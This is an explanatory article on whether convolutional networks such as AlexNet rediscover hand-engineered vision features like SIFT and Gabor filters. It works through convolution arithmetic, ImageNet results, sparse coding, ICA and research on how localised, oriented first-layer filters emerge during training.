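# Learned convolutional features compared with hand-engineered computer vision features

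## Classical vision pipelines and the networks that replaced them

Computer vision is the branch of computer science concerned with extracting information about the world from images. One of its central tasks is image classification, which means naming the object in a photograph. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and few of these numbers may match between two photographs of the same dog. Recognition systems therefore convert the pixels into features, which are quantities that vary less with lighting, position and pose, and use those features to classify the image.

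Until about 2012, researchers mostly designed computer vision features by hand. Convolutional neural networks, which fit their features to labelled examples, then took over most of the field. Some of the networks' learned filters resembled the ones people had designed, and some people claimed that the networks had rediscovered classical computer vision. Judging that claim requires knowing what each kind of system computes.

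### A photograph in a recogniser of about 2010

Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) give full settings for a strong classical system in *Return of the Devil in the Details*.

A classical vision pipeline begins by filtering the image. The simplest classical feature is an edge, a place where brightness changes sharply. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe the basic method, which is to convolve the image with a derivative filter and threshold the result. Researchers used banks of Gabor filters, which respond to edges and bars of particular orientations and widths, to classify textures and describe small regions.

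The recogniser does its filtering within SIFT, a local descriptor that summarises an image patch as histograms of its gradient orientations, using 128 numbers. Chatfield and colleagues double the size of the image and compute a SIFT descriptor every 3 pixels at seven scales, so one photograph yields many thousands of descriptors. They then use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which data vary most, to shorten each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80.

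The next stage, encoding and pooling, produces the one fixed-length vector per image that a classifier needs. A Gaussian mixture model divides the space of descriptors into 256 overlapping clusters. The encoding, a Fisher vector, records how the image's descriptors differ from each cluster in mean and in spread. With two numbers per cluster for each of the 80 descriptor dimensions, the vector has 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers. Pooling over the whole image discards position, so the system also encodes three strips and four quarters of the image separately, then joins all eight vectors into one of 327,680 numbers. Finally, a linear support vector machine (SVM) computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers.

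Only the SVM weights in this pipeline are learned from labelled examples, such as images marked "dog" or "bicycle". People designed the SIFT computation, and the PCA and mixture model are fitted to unlabelled descriptors with the aim of describing them well. If the classifier confuses two dog breeds because the descriptor has lost some detail of the fur, training cannot restore it. In *Deep Fisher Kernels*, Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert trained the mixture model jointly with the SVM, so that the labels influenced both, and accuracy improved. A convolutional network uses the labels to train all its layers, including the first, which takes the pixels as input.

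### One convolution by hand

A filter, or kernel, is a small array of weights. Convolution slides it over the image and, at each position, multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. Take a patch that is dark on the left (value 10) and bright on the right (value 90), and a 3×3 filter that subtracts the left neighbours of a pixel from the right ones:

```
patch                    filter         responses

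10  10  10  90  90  90   -1   0   1     0  240  240  0
10  10  10  90  90  90   -1   0   1     0  240  240  0
10  10  10  90  90  90   -1   0   1
10  10  10  90  90  90
```

At the top left, the filter covers only dark pixels. Each row contributes −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, so the response is 0. One pixel further right, each row covers the values 10, 10 and 90 and contributes −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, so the three rows give 240. The next position also gives 240, and the last covers only bright pixels and gives 0. The output is large at the edge and zero on either side.

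The filter is selective for orientation as well. If the edge ran horizontally, every row under the filter would be constant and the response would be 0 everywhere. If the patch were bright on the left and dark on the right, the response at the edge would be −240. (Strictly, mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it and call the unflipped version cross-correlation. Networks use the unflipped version, and since training sets the weights anyway, the difference has no consequence.)

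### The same photograph in a convolutional network

Yuille and Kersten trace convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 model of the visual cortex and to the trainable networks of Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1989. AlexNet changed the field. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered it in a 2012 recognition contest and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

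AlexNet takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels high, 11 wide and 3 colours deep, and applies them at every fourth pixel. The arithmetic is that of the example above, with 363 weights per filter in place of nine. Each filter produces its own map of responses, a channel. Filters in the second layer span 5×5 positions and 48 of these channels at once, so a single one can combine, say, a vertical edge in one place with a horizontal edge beside it. (The number is 48 and not 96 because the authors split the network between two graphics processors.)

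Each convolution is followed by a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes the function max(0, x). In the worked example, it leaves 240 unchanged and turns −240 into 0, so a layer needs two filters to keep both dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges. The network needs a nonlinear step between convolutions because two convolutions in a row without one are equivalent to a single larger convolution. The ReLU also speeds up training. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small test network reached 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs than with the older tanh function.

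In the first two layers a normalisation step follows. It divides the response *a*ᵢ of channel *i* by a quantity that grows with the responses of its neighbours at the same position:

*b*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ / (2 + 0.0001 · Σⱼ *a*ⱼ²)^0.75

The sum runs over five adjacent channels, including *i* itself, so a strong response in one channel damps the others. The classical pipeline has a similar step, and Sydorov and colleagues point out that groupwise normalisation helps in both kinds of system.

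Max pooling then takes the largest value in each 3×3 block of responses, moving the block two positions at a time. This shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to small shifts of the image. Classical systems used max pooling too. In *Learning Mid-Level Features for Recognition* (2010), published two years before AlexNet, Boureau, Bach and colleagues tried to explain its "remarkable performance".

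A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its response at one position, and it widens with each convolution or pooling step. In AlexNet's first layer, it is 11 pixels across. Neighbouring responses in that layer are 4 pixels apart, so a 3×3 pooling window covers 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. Pooled values are 8 pixels apart, so a 5×5 filter in the second layer covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. By the same arithmetic, the receptive field in the fifth and last convolutional layer is 163 pixels across, most of the width of the image. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer, then turn the result into probabilities for 1,000 classes.

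All 60 million weights come from one training procedure. They start as small random numbers. For a batch of 128 labelled images, the network computes its probabilities, and a loss *L* measures how little probability it gives to the correct labels. The chain rule of calculus, applied backwards through the layers, yields the derivative of *L* with respect to every weight *w*, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

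*w* ← *w* − ε · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ε is the learning rate. Krizhevsky and colleagues added momentum, which carries nine tenths of the previous step into the next, and shrank all weights slightly at each step. They went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times over five to six days.

The first layer learned filters selective for orientation and spatial frequency, along with some coloured blobs, even though the loss has no term for edges. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, trained a copy of the network for 305,000 steps and found that its first-layer filters were close to their final form after only 15,000.

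Set side by side, the two systems divide the work between designer and data as follows.

| Step | Recogniser of about 2010 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| First filters | Gradient filters with weights that people chose | 96 filters with weights from training on labels |
| Local pooling and normalisation | Part of the SIFT design | Also a design choice |
| Intermediate features | PCA and mixture model, fitted without labels | Four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on labels |
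| Classifier | Linear SVM, trained on labels | Last fully connected layer, trained on labels |

The second row matters when judging whether a network has features that count as rediscoveries of hand-engineered ones. People chose AlexNet's filter sizes, pooling and normalisation. They also chose convolution, which builds in the assumption that a filter useful in one part of an image is useful in every other part. When a network and SIFT both pool local filter responses over small regions, the similarity comes from the network's design, and only its learned weights can count as rediscovery.

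### The 2012 ImageNet contest

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was missing from a system's five best guesses. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), lists what each team used. The 2010 winner combined SIFT with a second hand-designed descriptor and an SVM, and had an error of 28.2%. The 2011 winner used Fisher vectors and linear SVMs and reached 25.8%, though on a somewhat different set of categories.

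In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the best entry built on engineered features came from the University of Tokyo. It averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors and had an error of 26.2%. Three other teams using engineered features had errors between 27.0% and 29.6%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported an error of 18.2% for a single AlexNet network and 16.4% for an average of five. Adding two networks pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection lowered the error to 15.3%, the figure people usually quote. The fairest comparison is 16.4% with 26.2%, since both entries averaged several models and used only the contest's data.

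In the 2013 ImageNet competition, the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks, and the winning classification error fell to 11.7%. Engineered features lasted longest in object detection, where a system must also locate each object. The 2013 detection winner still relied on densely sampled colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. In 2014 Google's GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, won classification with an error of 6.7% and won one of the two detection tracks. In 2026 Birchfield wrote in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that deep learning had "eclipsed nearly all of the old methods", though 29 of the book's 44 chapters still teach classical material, much of it the geometry of cameras and scenes.

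AlexNet's 2012 lead over classical systems may have come partly from data augmentation, since it also trained on cropped and mirrored copies of its images, which classical systems rarely did. Chatfield and colleagues gave both kinds of system the same augmentation and the same linear classifier, and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of about 10,000 photographs and twenty object classes. Augmentation raised mean average precision (mAP), for which higher is better, by about 3 points on each side. The best Fisher vectors then reached 68.0 and a medium-sized convolutional network reached 79.9, so augmentation explains little of the gap. The remaining 12 points reflect both the network's architecture and its earlier training on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images, which the Fisher vectors could not use.

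### Four tests of rediscovery

Sydorov and colleagues state the claim of rediscovery about as strongly as anyone. On natural images, they write, the first stages of a convolutional network always come to compute local gradient orientations and pool them over small regions, which is also how SIFT works. A statement like this can mean at least four things, each with its own test:

1. Shape: the filters look alike, or the responses vary in the same way with a property of the stimulus such as orientation.
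2. Information: whatever one can recover about the image from one representation, one can also recover from the other.
3. Substitution: one can take the place of the other in a working system with little loss of accuracy.
4. Construction: both systems build the feature from earlier features by the same steps.

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the rest, as another result from Chatfield and colleagues illustrates. Features from one of their networks scored 80.10 mAP alone and 80.14 with Fisher vectors added. For this task and this classifier, the Fisher vectors therefore held almost no useful information that the network's features lacked, which passes the information test in one direction. But replacing the network's features with Fisher vectors lowers the score by 12 points, to 68.0, which fails the substitution test.

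Filters that look different can also carry the same information. Let *d*ₓ be the response of the 3×3 filter above, and let *d*ᵧ be the response of the same filter turned on its side, so that it detects horizontal edges. A second system might compute *d*ₓ + *d*ᵧ and *d*ₓ − *d*ᵧ, using two diagonal filters that look like neither of the originals. Half the sum of these new responses is *d*ₓ and half their difference is *d*ᵧ, so the two pairs carry identical information. Replacing one pair with the other breaks the system if the next layer's weights stay fixed, because that layer receives the wrong inputs, but nothing is lost if those weights are adjusted to match. Substitution experiments that retrain the rest of the network are therefore much easier to pass than those that do not.

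Construction is the hardest of the four to establish without looking inside the program. One program might blur an image with a 3×3 filter and then apply the 3×3 derivative filter, while another might apply a single 5×5 filter that does both at once. Their outputs agree on every image, so the two programs pass the first three tests perfectly, and a researcher can tell them apart only by reading the weights.

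## First-layer filters and Gabor functions

The claim that convolutional networks rediscover hand-engineered features is easiest to test in the first layer. Filters in this layer take pixels as input, so researchers can display their weights as small colour pictures and compare their shapes with those of designed filters. The usual choice is the Gabor filter, a wave that fades with distance from its centre.

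### The formula and a small kernel

A two-dimensional Gabor filter is a cosine wave multiplied by a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of statistics. In the form given in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), with a wavelength λ in place of a frequency, the weight at position (*x*, *y*) is

*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*′² + γ²*y*′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2π*x*′/λ + ψ)

where *x*′ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y*′ = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ are the coordinates after a rotation by θ. Five numbers fix the shape:

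- θ is the direction in which the wave oscillates. At θ = 0 the stripes are vertical.
- λ is the wavelength, the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- ψ is the phase, which shifts the stripes within the envelope.
- σ is the width of the Gaussian envelope.
- γ is the aspect ratio. At γ = 0.5 the envelope is twice as long along the stripes as across them.

For a small example, take θ = 0, λ = 4, σ² = 2 and γ = 1, with *x* and *y* running from −2 to 2. The Gaussian factor is then exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/4). With ψ = −π/2 the cosine becomes a sine, and its values in the five columns are 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. The weight at *x* = 1, *y* = 1 is exp(−0.5) × 1 = 0.61. With ψ = 0 the wave's values are −1, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The two kernels are:

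```
ψ = −π/2                           ψ = 0

0  −0.29   0   0.29   0            −0.14   0   0.37   0   −0.14
0  −0.61   0   0.61   0            −0.29   0   0.78   0   −0.29
0  −0.78   0   0.78   0            −0.37   0   1.00   0   −0.37
0  −0.61   0   0.61   0            −0.29   0   0.78   0   −0.29
0  −0.29   0   0.29   0            −0.14   0   0.37   0   −0.14
```

The left kernel is the derivative filter from the previous section with its weights tapering off above and below. On the same edge, from 10 to 90, it gives 80 × 2.56 = 205, where 2.56 is the sum of its positive weights. It gives 0 on a horizontal edge and on a bright vertical line one pixel wide, centred under the kernel. The right kernel responds strongly to that line, giving 272 if the line has the value 90 on a background of 10. Phase therefore determines whether the kernel detects edges or bars. The right kernel's weights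 sum to 0.87 instead of 0, so it also responds to uniform brightness. Designers often subtract the mean weight to prevent this.

The filter's appearance also depends on the ratio of σ to λ. If the envelope is much wider than the wavelength, the filter becomes a grating that covers the whole kernel. If it is much narrower, hardly any of the wave remains, and at ψ = 0 the filter is a plain blob. Both extremes appear in trained networks.

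In practice people use a bank of Gabor filters. *GaborNet* (2019) gives a standard recipe in which wavelengths start at 4 pixels and increase by a factor of √2 (4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 and so on), with several orientations at each wavelength. The bank in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) has four orientations, 45 degrees apart, and wavelengths of 5.66 and 8 pixels.

### Textures and simple cells

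A texture is a pattern that repeats inexactly, such as cloth or gravel. Cloth with fine vertical threads produces strong responses in the vertical filter whose wavelength matches the spacing of the threads. Averaging the strength of each filter's response over a small region gives a short description of the texture there. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) calls the filters particularly appropriate for telling textures apart. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019) lists character recognition, edge detection and face recognition as other classical uses.

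Neuroscientists use the same function to model simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in V1 and found that different cells responded to stripes at different angles. In the model, the Gabor weight at each point describes how light there raises or lowers the cell's response. Engineers have also used physiological measurements to design filters. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), for example, takes an aspect ratio of 0.5 and two to four visible oscillations from measurements of receptive fields in early visual cortex.

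### What trained first layers contain

Most of AlexNet's first-layer filters look like Gabor filters, and the rest are mainly coloured blobs. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the filters on one of the network's two graphics processors were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. This split appeared in every training run, regardless of the random starting weights.

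Researchers who later catalogued the early units of InceptionV1 found the same two families, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, in the first layer of every vision model they examined. A colour-contrast detector responds to one colour on one side of its receptive field and a roughly complementary colour on the other, such as blue against yellow. The Gabor filters nearly always came in pairs with opposite signs.

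InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, was the least tidy of these. Most of its units belong to the two families, but the researchers called them "messy". They suggested that the gradient had not reached the early layers very well during training, but said they had no way of knowing. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so in a deep network the gradient reaching the first layer can be weak or erratic. InceptionV1 was built before batch normalisation and Adam, which ease this problem, came into general use. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread during training, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. AlexNet had neither technique and still learned clean filters. This is compatible with the suggestion, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights and InceptionV1 has 22, but it does not test whether the suggestion is correct.

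First layers also commonly contain blob-like filters. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports a mixture of oriented filters and round, Gaussian-like ones in the first layer of a trained network. When the network was retrained with an additional filtering layer in front, the layer behind it contained only sharply oriented filters.

### How well the formula fits

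Researchers usually judge by eye whether a filter is Gabor-like. They can measure the resemblance by fitting a Gabor function to the trained weights and calculating the residual error. The Lie symmetries study fitted its filters this way, but then kept only the 48 that correlated best with their fitted functions. That suited its analysis of the orientations of oriented filters, but it makes the fits weak evidence of how well Gabor functions describe the layer as a whole.

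In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) fitted a Gabor function to every convolutional filter in AlexNet and in two deeper networks also trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The function had a round envelope (γ = 1), and they adjusted its frequency, orientation and width by least squares. They measured the fit by root-mean-square (RMS) error, the typical difference between a trained weight and the fitted one. In AlexNet's first layer, the median error was below 0.04, and 95% of the filters had errors below 0.15. For comparison, adding noise of about 6% of the range of its values to a perfect Gabor filter produced an error of 0.04. The worst fits came from filters that were nearly flat or had no visible structure.

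The errors in the first layers of ResNet-50 and VGG16 were larger, and VGG16's were the largest. Hadji and Wildes suggest that kernel size may be the reason, since AlexNet's first-layer kernels are 11 pixels wide, ResNet-50's are 7 and VGG16's are 3.

In AlexNet's later layers, the median RMS error fell below 0.02, and the paper concludes that networks learn Gabor-like filters at every depth. That conclusion is weaker than the one about the first layer, for two reasons. First, RMS error is in the same units as the weights, so a layer with small weights will show small errors whatever shapes it contains, unless all filters are first scaled to the same magnitude. For example, a filter whose weights are all around 0.02 differs by only about 0.02 from a filter of zeros. Second, a 3×3 filter in the later layers has only nine weights, and a function with several adjustable parameters can come close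 to many sets of nine numbers. Fitting the same function to untrained random filters of the same size and scale would show how much of the fit is due to training.

### Colour

The Gabor formula describes a single plane of weights, but a first-layer filter has three, one each for red, green and blue. The simplest extension multiplies one Gabor function by three colour weights. The filter responds to brightness if the weights are (1, 1, 1) and to differences between red and green if they are (1, −1, 0). In the second case, the filter ignores grey edges because the red and green planes cancel. For the same reason, averaging its three planes before fitting a Gabor function gives zero everywhere.

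This extension works well for at least one kind of network. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, trained a small network on unlabelled colour photographs from ImageNet. Each first-layer filter was a wave in only one of three colour channels: grey, red against green, or blue against yellow. These are roughly the channels that result from recombining red, green and blue so that they are uncorrelated across natural images. Colour and spatial pattern were thus separate properties of each filter. The extended formula could not fit a filter whose red and blue planes contained edges at different orientations.

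### Sparse coding

The best-known explanation of why Gabor-like filters appear is sixteen years older than AlexNet and uses no labels. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field described a small image patch *I* as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with coefficients *a*ᵢ. They looked for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

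*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + β Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pixels and measures how badly the patterns reconstruct the patch. The second penalizes nonzero coefficients, typically with *S*(*a*) = |*a*| or log(1 + *a*²), and β sets the balance between the two. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm finds the best coefficients for each patch while the patterns stay fixed. It then moves the patterns slightly in the direction that lowers *E* on average over many patches.

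The penalty favours patterns that each explain a lot on their own. Suppose a patch consists of one edge, and one of the patterns is exactly that edge. The coefficients of this pattern and a second one are then (1, 0), and the penalty with *S* = |*a*| is 1. Replacing the two patterns with two equal mixtures of them reconstructs the patch just as well, but the coefficients become (0.71, 0.71) and the penalty rises to 1.41. The sum of the squared coefficients is 1 in both cases, so a method based only on variance cannot distinguish the two sets of patterns.

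The patterns that Olshausen and Field obtained from photographs were localised, oriented and restricted to a band of frequencies, like Gabor filters and the receptive fields of simple cells. Photographs suit a sparse code because most parts of them contain few strong edges, so a Gabor filter's response is near zero over most of an image and large in a few places.

### Independent component analysis and excess kurtosis

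Independent component analysis (ICA) produces similar filters by finding directions in which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. The first step is to whiten the patches by rescaling and recombining the pixels until they are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. The method then finds a filter *w* of length 1 that maximises the average of *G*(*w* · *x*) over all patches *x*, where *w* · *x* is the filter's response and *G* measures departure from the Gaussian.

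The classical choice for *G* is based on excess kurtosis. For a response *s* with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the average of *s*⁴ minus 3, and it is 0 for a Gaussian. A response that is 0 on 90% of patches and ±3.16 on the remaining 10% has variance 1, a fourth moment of 10 and an excess kurtosis of 7. A response that is always +1 or −1, with equal probability, has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. High values therefore correspond to rare, strong responses, which sparse coding also favors.

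*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) compares AlexNet's first-layer filters with those obtained by applying ICA and PCA to the same 100,000 ImageNet patches. The ICA filters resemble AlexNet's, while the PCA filters are waves that extend over the entire patch. PCA maximises the variance of the response, and in photographs the correlation between two pixels depends much more on the distance between them than on their location, so the solutions are waves with no preferred position. Correlations between pairs of pixels can therefore explain why filters have a frequency and an orientation, but explaining why they are confined to one place requires higher-order statistics.

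### From image statistics to gradient descent

ICA explicitly maximises non-Gaussianity, while AlexNet minimises a classification error. To look for a link, Ricci and colleagues tracked the excess kurtosis, a measure of non-Gaussianity, of first-layer responses in three convolutional networks as they trained on ImageNet. The kurtosis began near zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. Rough versions of AlexNet's Gabor filters appeared during this rise and sharpened afterwards. The timing agrees with that reported by Agrawal and colleagues, who found that first-layer filters were close to their final form after 15,000 steps.

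The theoretical part of the paper is about how many examples an algorithm needs to find a single non-Gaussian direction. The inputs are vectors of *d* numbers that are Gaussian in every direction except one, *v*. Whitening removes any trace of *v* from the variances and correlations, so only higher-order statistics can reveal it. The overlap between the filter *w* and this direction is α = *w* · *v*. The lowest power of α in the loss is α⁴, so when α is small the slope is roughly proportional to α³. A random starting filter has an overlap of about 1/√*d*. For a grey 11×11 patch, *d* is 121, the overlap is about 0.09, and its cube is less than 0.001. The loss is therefore almost flat at the start, and the algorithm may take a long time to make any progress.

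Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of *d*⁴ examples to get off this plateau. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, given one new example per step, needs about *d*³. Smoothing the loss reduces this to about *d*², the best that any efficient algorithm is known to achieve, but this requires choosing *G* to suit the data. For *d* = 121, ignoring constant factors, these are about 214 million, 1.8 million and 15,000 examples.

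FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction more easily in real photographs than in data from the model. On ImageNet patches, it made no progress with 2*d* examples but succeeded with 2*d*². The authors tried and rejected two other explanations for why photographs are easier, and attribute it to how strongly non-Gaussian they are. The theory explains how gradient descent can find a hidden direction, and how quickly, but not why that direction should be a Gabor filter, since *v* in the model is arbitrary. The authors describe finding a synthetic data model that produces localised, oriented filters as an open problem.

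Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separated two kinds of information in an image. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases determine where the waves line up to form edges. The researchers trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on images in which the two classes had exchanged phases. Early in training the exchange made little difference, so the network was relying on amplitudes. Later it performed worse on the exchanged images than on the originals, which shows that it had begun to use phases.

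When all frequencies are equally strong, learning from phases alone requires on the order of *N*³ examples for inputs of size *N*. In photographs, power falls steadily with frequency, and the paper shows that such a spectrum can reduce the number of examples needed to nearly *N*, even when the spectrum itself doesn't help distinguish the classes. This makes it more plausible that an ordinary network learns edge structure early in training.

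### How a filter becomes localised

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, study a more limited question: why a filter that could spread over its whole input shrinks to a small part of it. Their inputs are one-dimensional rows of values in two classes. In one class the correlations between neighbouring values reach further than in the other, and a single unit with a ReLU learns to tell the two apart. Early in training its weights *w* change at a rate proportional to

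*A*(Σ₁*w* / √(*w*ᵀΣ₁*w*)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)*w*

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the function *A* acts on each position separately. The first term determines the shape of the weights, and the second mainly limits their size. If *A* grows faster than linearly, positions where the smoothed weights are already large gain an advantage over the others, and the filter shrinks to a single bump. If *A* grows more slowly, this advantage disappears and the weights settle into a wave across the whole input.

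The shape of *A* depends on how individual input values are distributed. Sufficiently negative excess kurtosis makes *A* grow faster than linearly and produces localised filters, while sufficiently positive excess kurtosis produces waves. In simulations with inputs of +1 and −1, which have an excess kurtosis of −2, the equation predicted the exact position of the bump in 26 of 28 runs. In networks of ten units with a fixed second layer, an excess kurtosis of −0.93 gave localised filters and 3.28 gave waves. When the second layer also learned, some filters remained spread out even on data that favoured localisation.

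This result complicates the comparison with ICA. Lufkin and colleagues ran FastICA on inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66 and obtained localised filters, although their theory predicts that a network would learn waves from such inputs. ICA exploits any departure from the Gaussian, whatever its sign. They also proved that the unit always learns a wave when the inputs follow any of a broad family of distributions called elliptical. In one of their examples, the unit's response had infinite kurtosis throughout, and its filter was still a wave. High kurtosis in a filter's responses therefore does not guarantee a localised filter, and the rise in kurtosis that Ricci and colleagues measured in AlexNet may accompany the formation of Gabor filters without causing it.

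The two papers also measure different kinds of kurtosis. One reports the kurtosis of filter responses to photographs, and the other, by Lufkin and colleagues, reports the kurtosis of single input values in artificial data. Lufkin and colleagues did not train on photographs, and their filters have a position but no preferred orientation. A complete account of how AlexNet learns Gabor filters would have to explain both position and orientation in a network trained on photographs.

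### Architecture and training task

Hadji and Wildes reject the premise that image statistics are responsible. In their view, convolution itself leads to Gabor filters. Their argument begins with a standard fact. If one convolves a complex wave *e*^(*iux*) with any kernel *h*, the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant:

∫ *e*^(*iu*(*x*−*a*)) *h*(*a*) d*a* = *e*^(*iux*) · ∫ *e*^(−*iua*) *h*(*a*) d*a*

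Waves are thus the eigenfunctions of convolution, the inputs that it changes only in size and phase. Since a kernel covers a limited area, Hadji and Wildes multiply the wave by a window that fades towards the edges, which gives a Gabor filter. They propose that this is the natural filter for any convolutional layer to learn, whatever the data. In support, they cite Ralph Linsker's 1986 work, in which training on random noise produced oriented filters.

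The argument is incomplete because the equation holds for every kernel *h*, including a random one. It describes what a kernel does to waves and does not imply that the kernel must itself be a wave. Something else must favor Gabor filters over other kernels, and the obvious candidates are the data and the training task.

Experiments by Torralba and Weiss show how much first-layer filters depend on the training task. They used contrastive learning, in which a network receives two altered copies of each image and learns to give them similar outputs while giving different images different outputs. Their network had 256 first-layer filters of 11×11 pixels, followed by a nonlinearity, an average over all positions and a linear layer. When the two copies were only shifted crops, the filters became waves that filled the kernel from edge to edge. The same happened with CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs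 in ten classes, with ImageNet and even with artificial noise. Convolution and real photographs are therefore not enough to make the waves fade toward the edges of the kernel, as they do in a Gabor filter.

Torralba and Weiss proved that waves are the optimal filters in this setting. Shifting an image changes the phases of its waves but not their strengths, so a network that measures strengths gives both copies the same output. The filters became localised only when the researchers used the stronger alterations common in practice: crops of varying size and proportions, mirror images and nonlinear changes of colour. They presume that localised filters give more similar outputs under those changes. A likely reason is that resizing a crop changes the wavelength of every pattern in it, and a wave that fills the kernel responds to a narrower range of wavelengths than a localised one. The averaging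 over positions may also matter, since it discards the location of a feature, whereas AlexNet passes locations on to its next layer, where they are useful.

### A trained network without Gabor filters

The clearest counterexample is *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026), which compared five networks with the same small architecture. Four were trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different learning rule, and the fifth kept its random starting weights. The four rules were backpropagation, which was also used to train AlexNet; feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random weights; predictive coding, in which each layer reduces its own prediction error; and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which adjusts a weight according to the relative timing of simulated nerve impulses.

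In all five networks, the first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours with no oriented Gabor-like patterns. Leutenegger also scored each filter by dividing the strength of the strongest frequency in its Fourier transform by the average strength over all frequencies. The table gives each network's mean score, the spread of its scores, and its accuracy on test images.

| Learning rule | Gabor score | Test accuracy |
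|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.99 ± 0.52 | 75.0% |
| Feedback alignment | 1.82 ± 0.36 | 38.8% |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 1.79 ± 0.47 | 57.4% |
| Predictive coding | 1.73 ± 0.45 | 56.7% |
| None (random weights) | 1.73 ± 0.45 | 10.0% |

Backpropagation exceeds random weights by 0.26, about half the spread within either group. A network can evidently reach 75% on this task with a first layer that looks nothing like a Gabor bank. A later revision of the paper withdrew the claim that its main result, on similarity to brain activity, was robust, but this did not concern the filter analysis.

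The score is crude, as Leutenegger acknowledges. The filters are 3×3, so the Fourier transform of each plane has nine frequencies. The 3×3 derivative filter from the previous section splits its strength equally between two of them and would score 9/2 = 4.5. A uniform patch puts all its strength into one and would score 9, unless the calculation leaves out the zero frequency. A high score therefore does not prove that a filter is oriented. The low scores are more informative, since 1.99 is far below the 4.5 of a simple edge detector.

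Leutenegger attributes the colour patches to training on CIFAR-10. The companion paper, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), gives training details that point to other possible causes.

Kernel size is the most obvious reason that some first-layer filters fit Gabor functions poorly. A 3×3 kernel is too small to hold one cycle of a wave with a 4-pixel wavelength, the shortest in a standard Gabor bank, or the envelope around it. It can hold at most a derivative or a small bar. VGG16 has 3×3 kernels in its first layer, and it had the largest first-layer errors in the fits by Hadji and Wildes even though it was trained on ImageNet.

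Training was also short. The network was trained on 8,000 images for 40 passes in batches of 128, or about 2,500 steps. In the ImageNet networks that Ricci and colleagues followed, Gabor filters formed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so this run would have stopped partway through that process. However, step counts are not exactly comparable between networks with different optimisers and data, and this network could already classify most test images correctly.

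The images are probably not the whole explanation. Torralba and Weiss also trained on CIFAR-10, and their 11×11 filters became clean oriented waves, so these small photographs contain enough structure to produce filters with an orientation and frequency. But their task was different, and they used all 50,000 images.

The result is different at a larger scale. Leutenegger compared the similarities among 720 photographs in each network with those computed from a bank of Gabor filters. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet matched the Gabor bank far better than the untrained small network did. But the two networks differ in kernel size, training images, number of training steps and depth. Retraining the small network with 11×11 kernels in its first layer and everything else unchanged would show how much of the difference is due to kernel size.

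## Replacing learned filters with hand-designed ones

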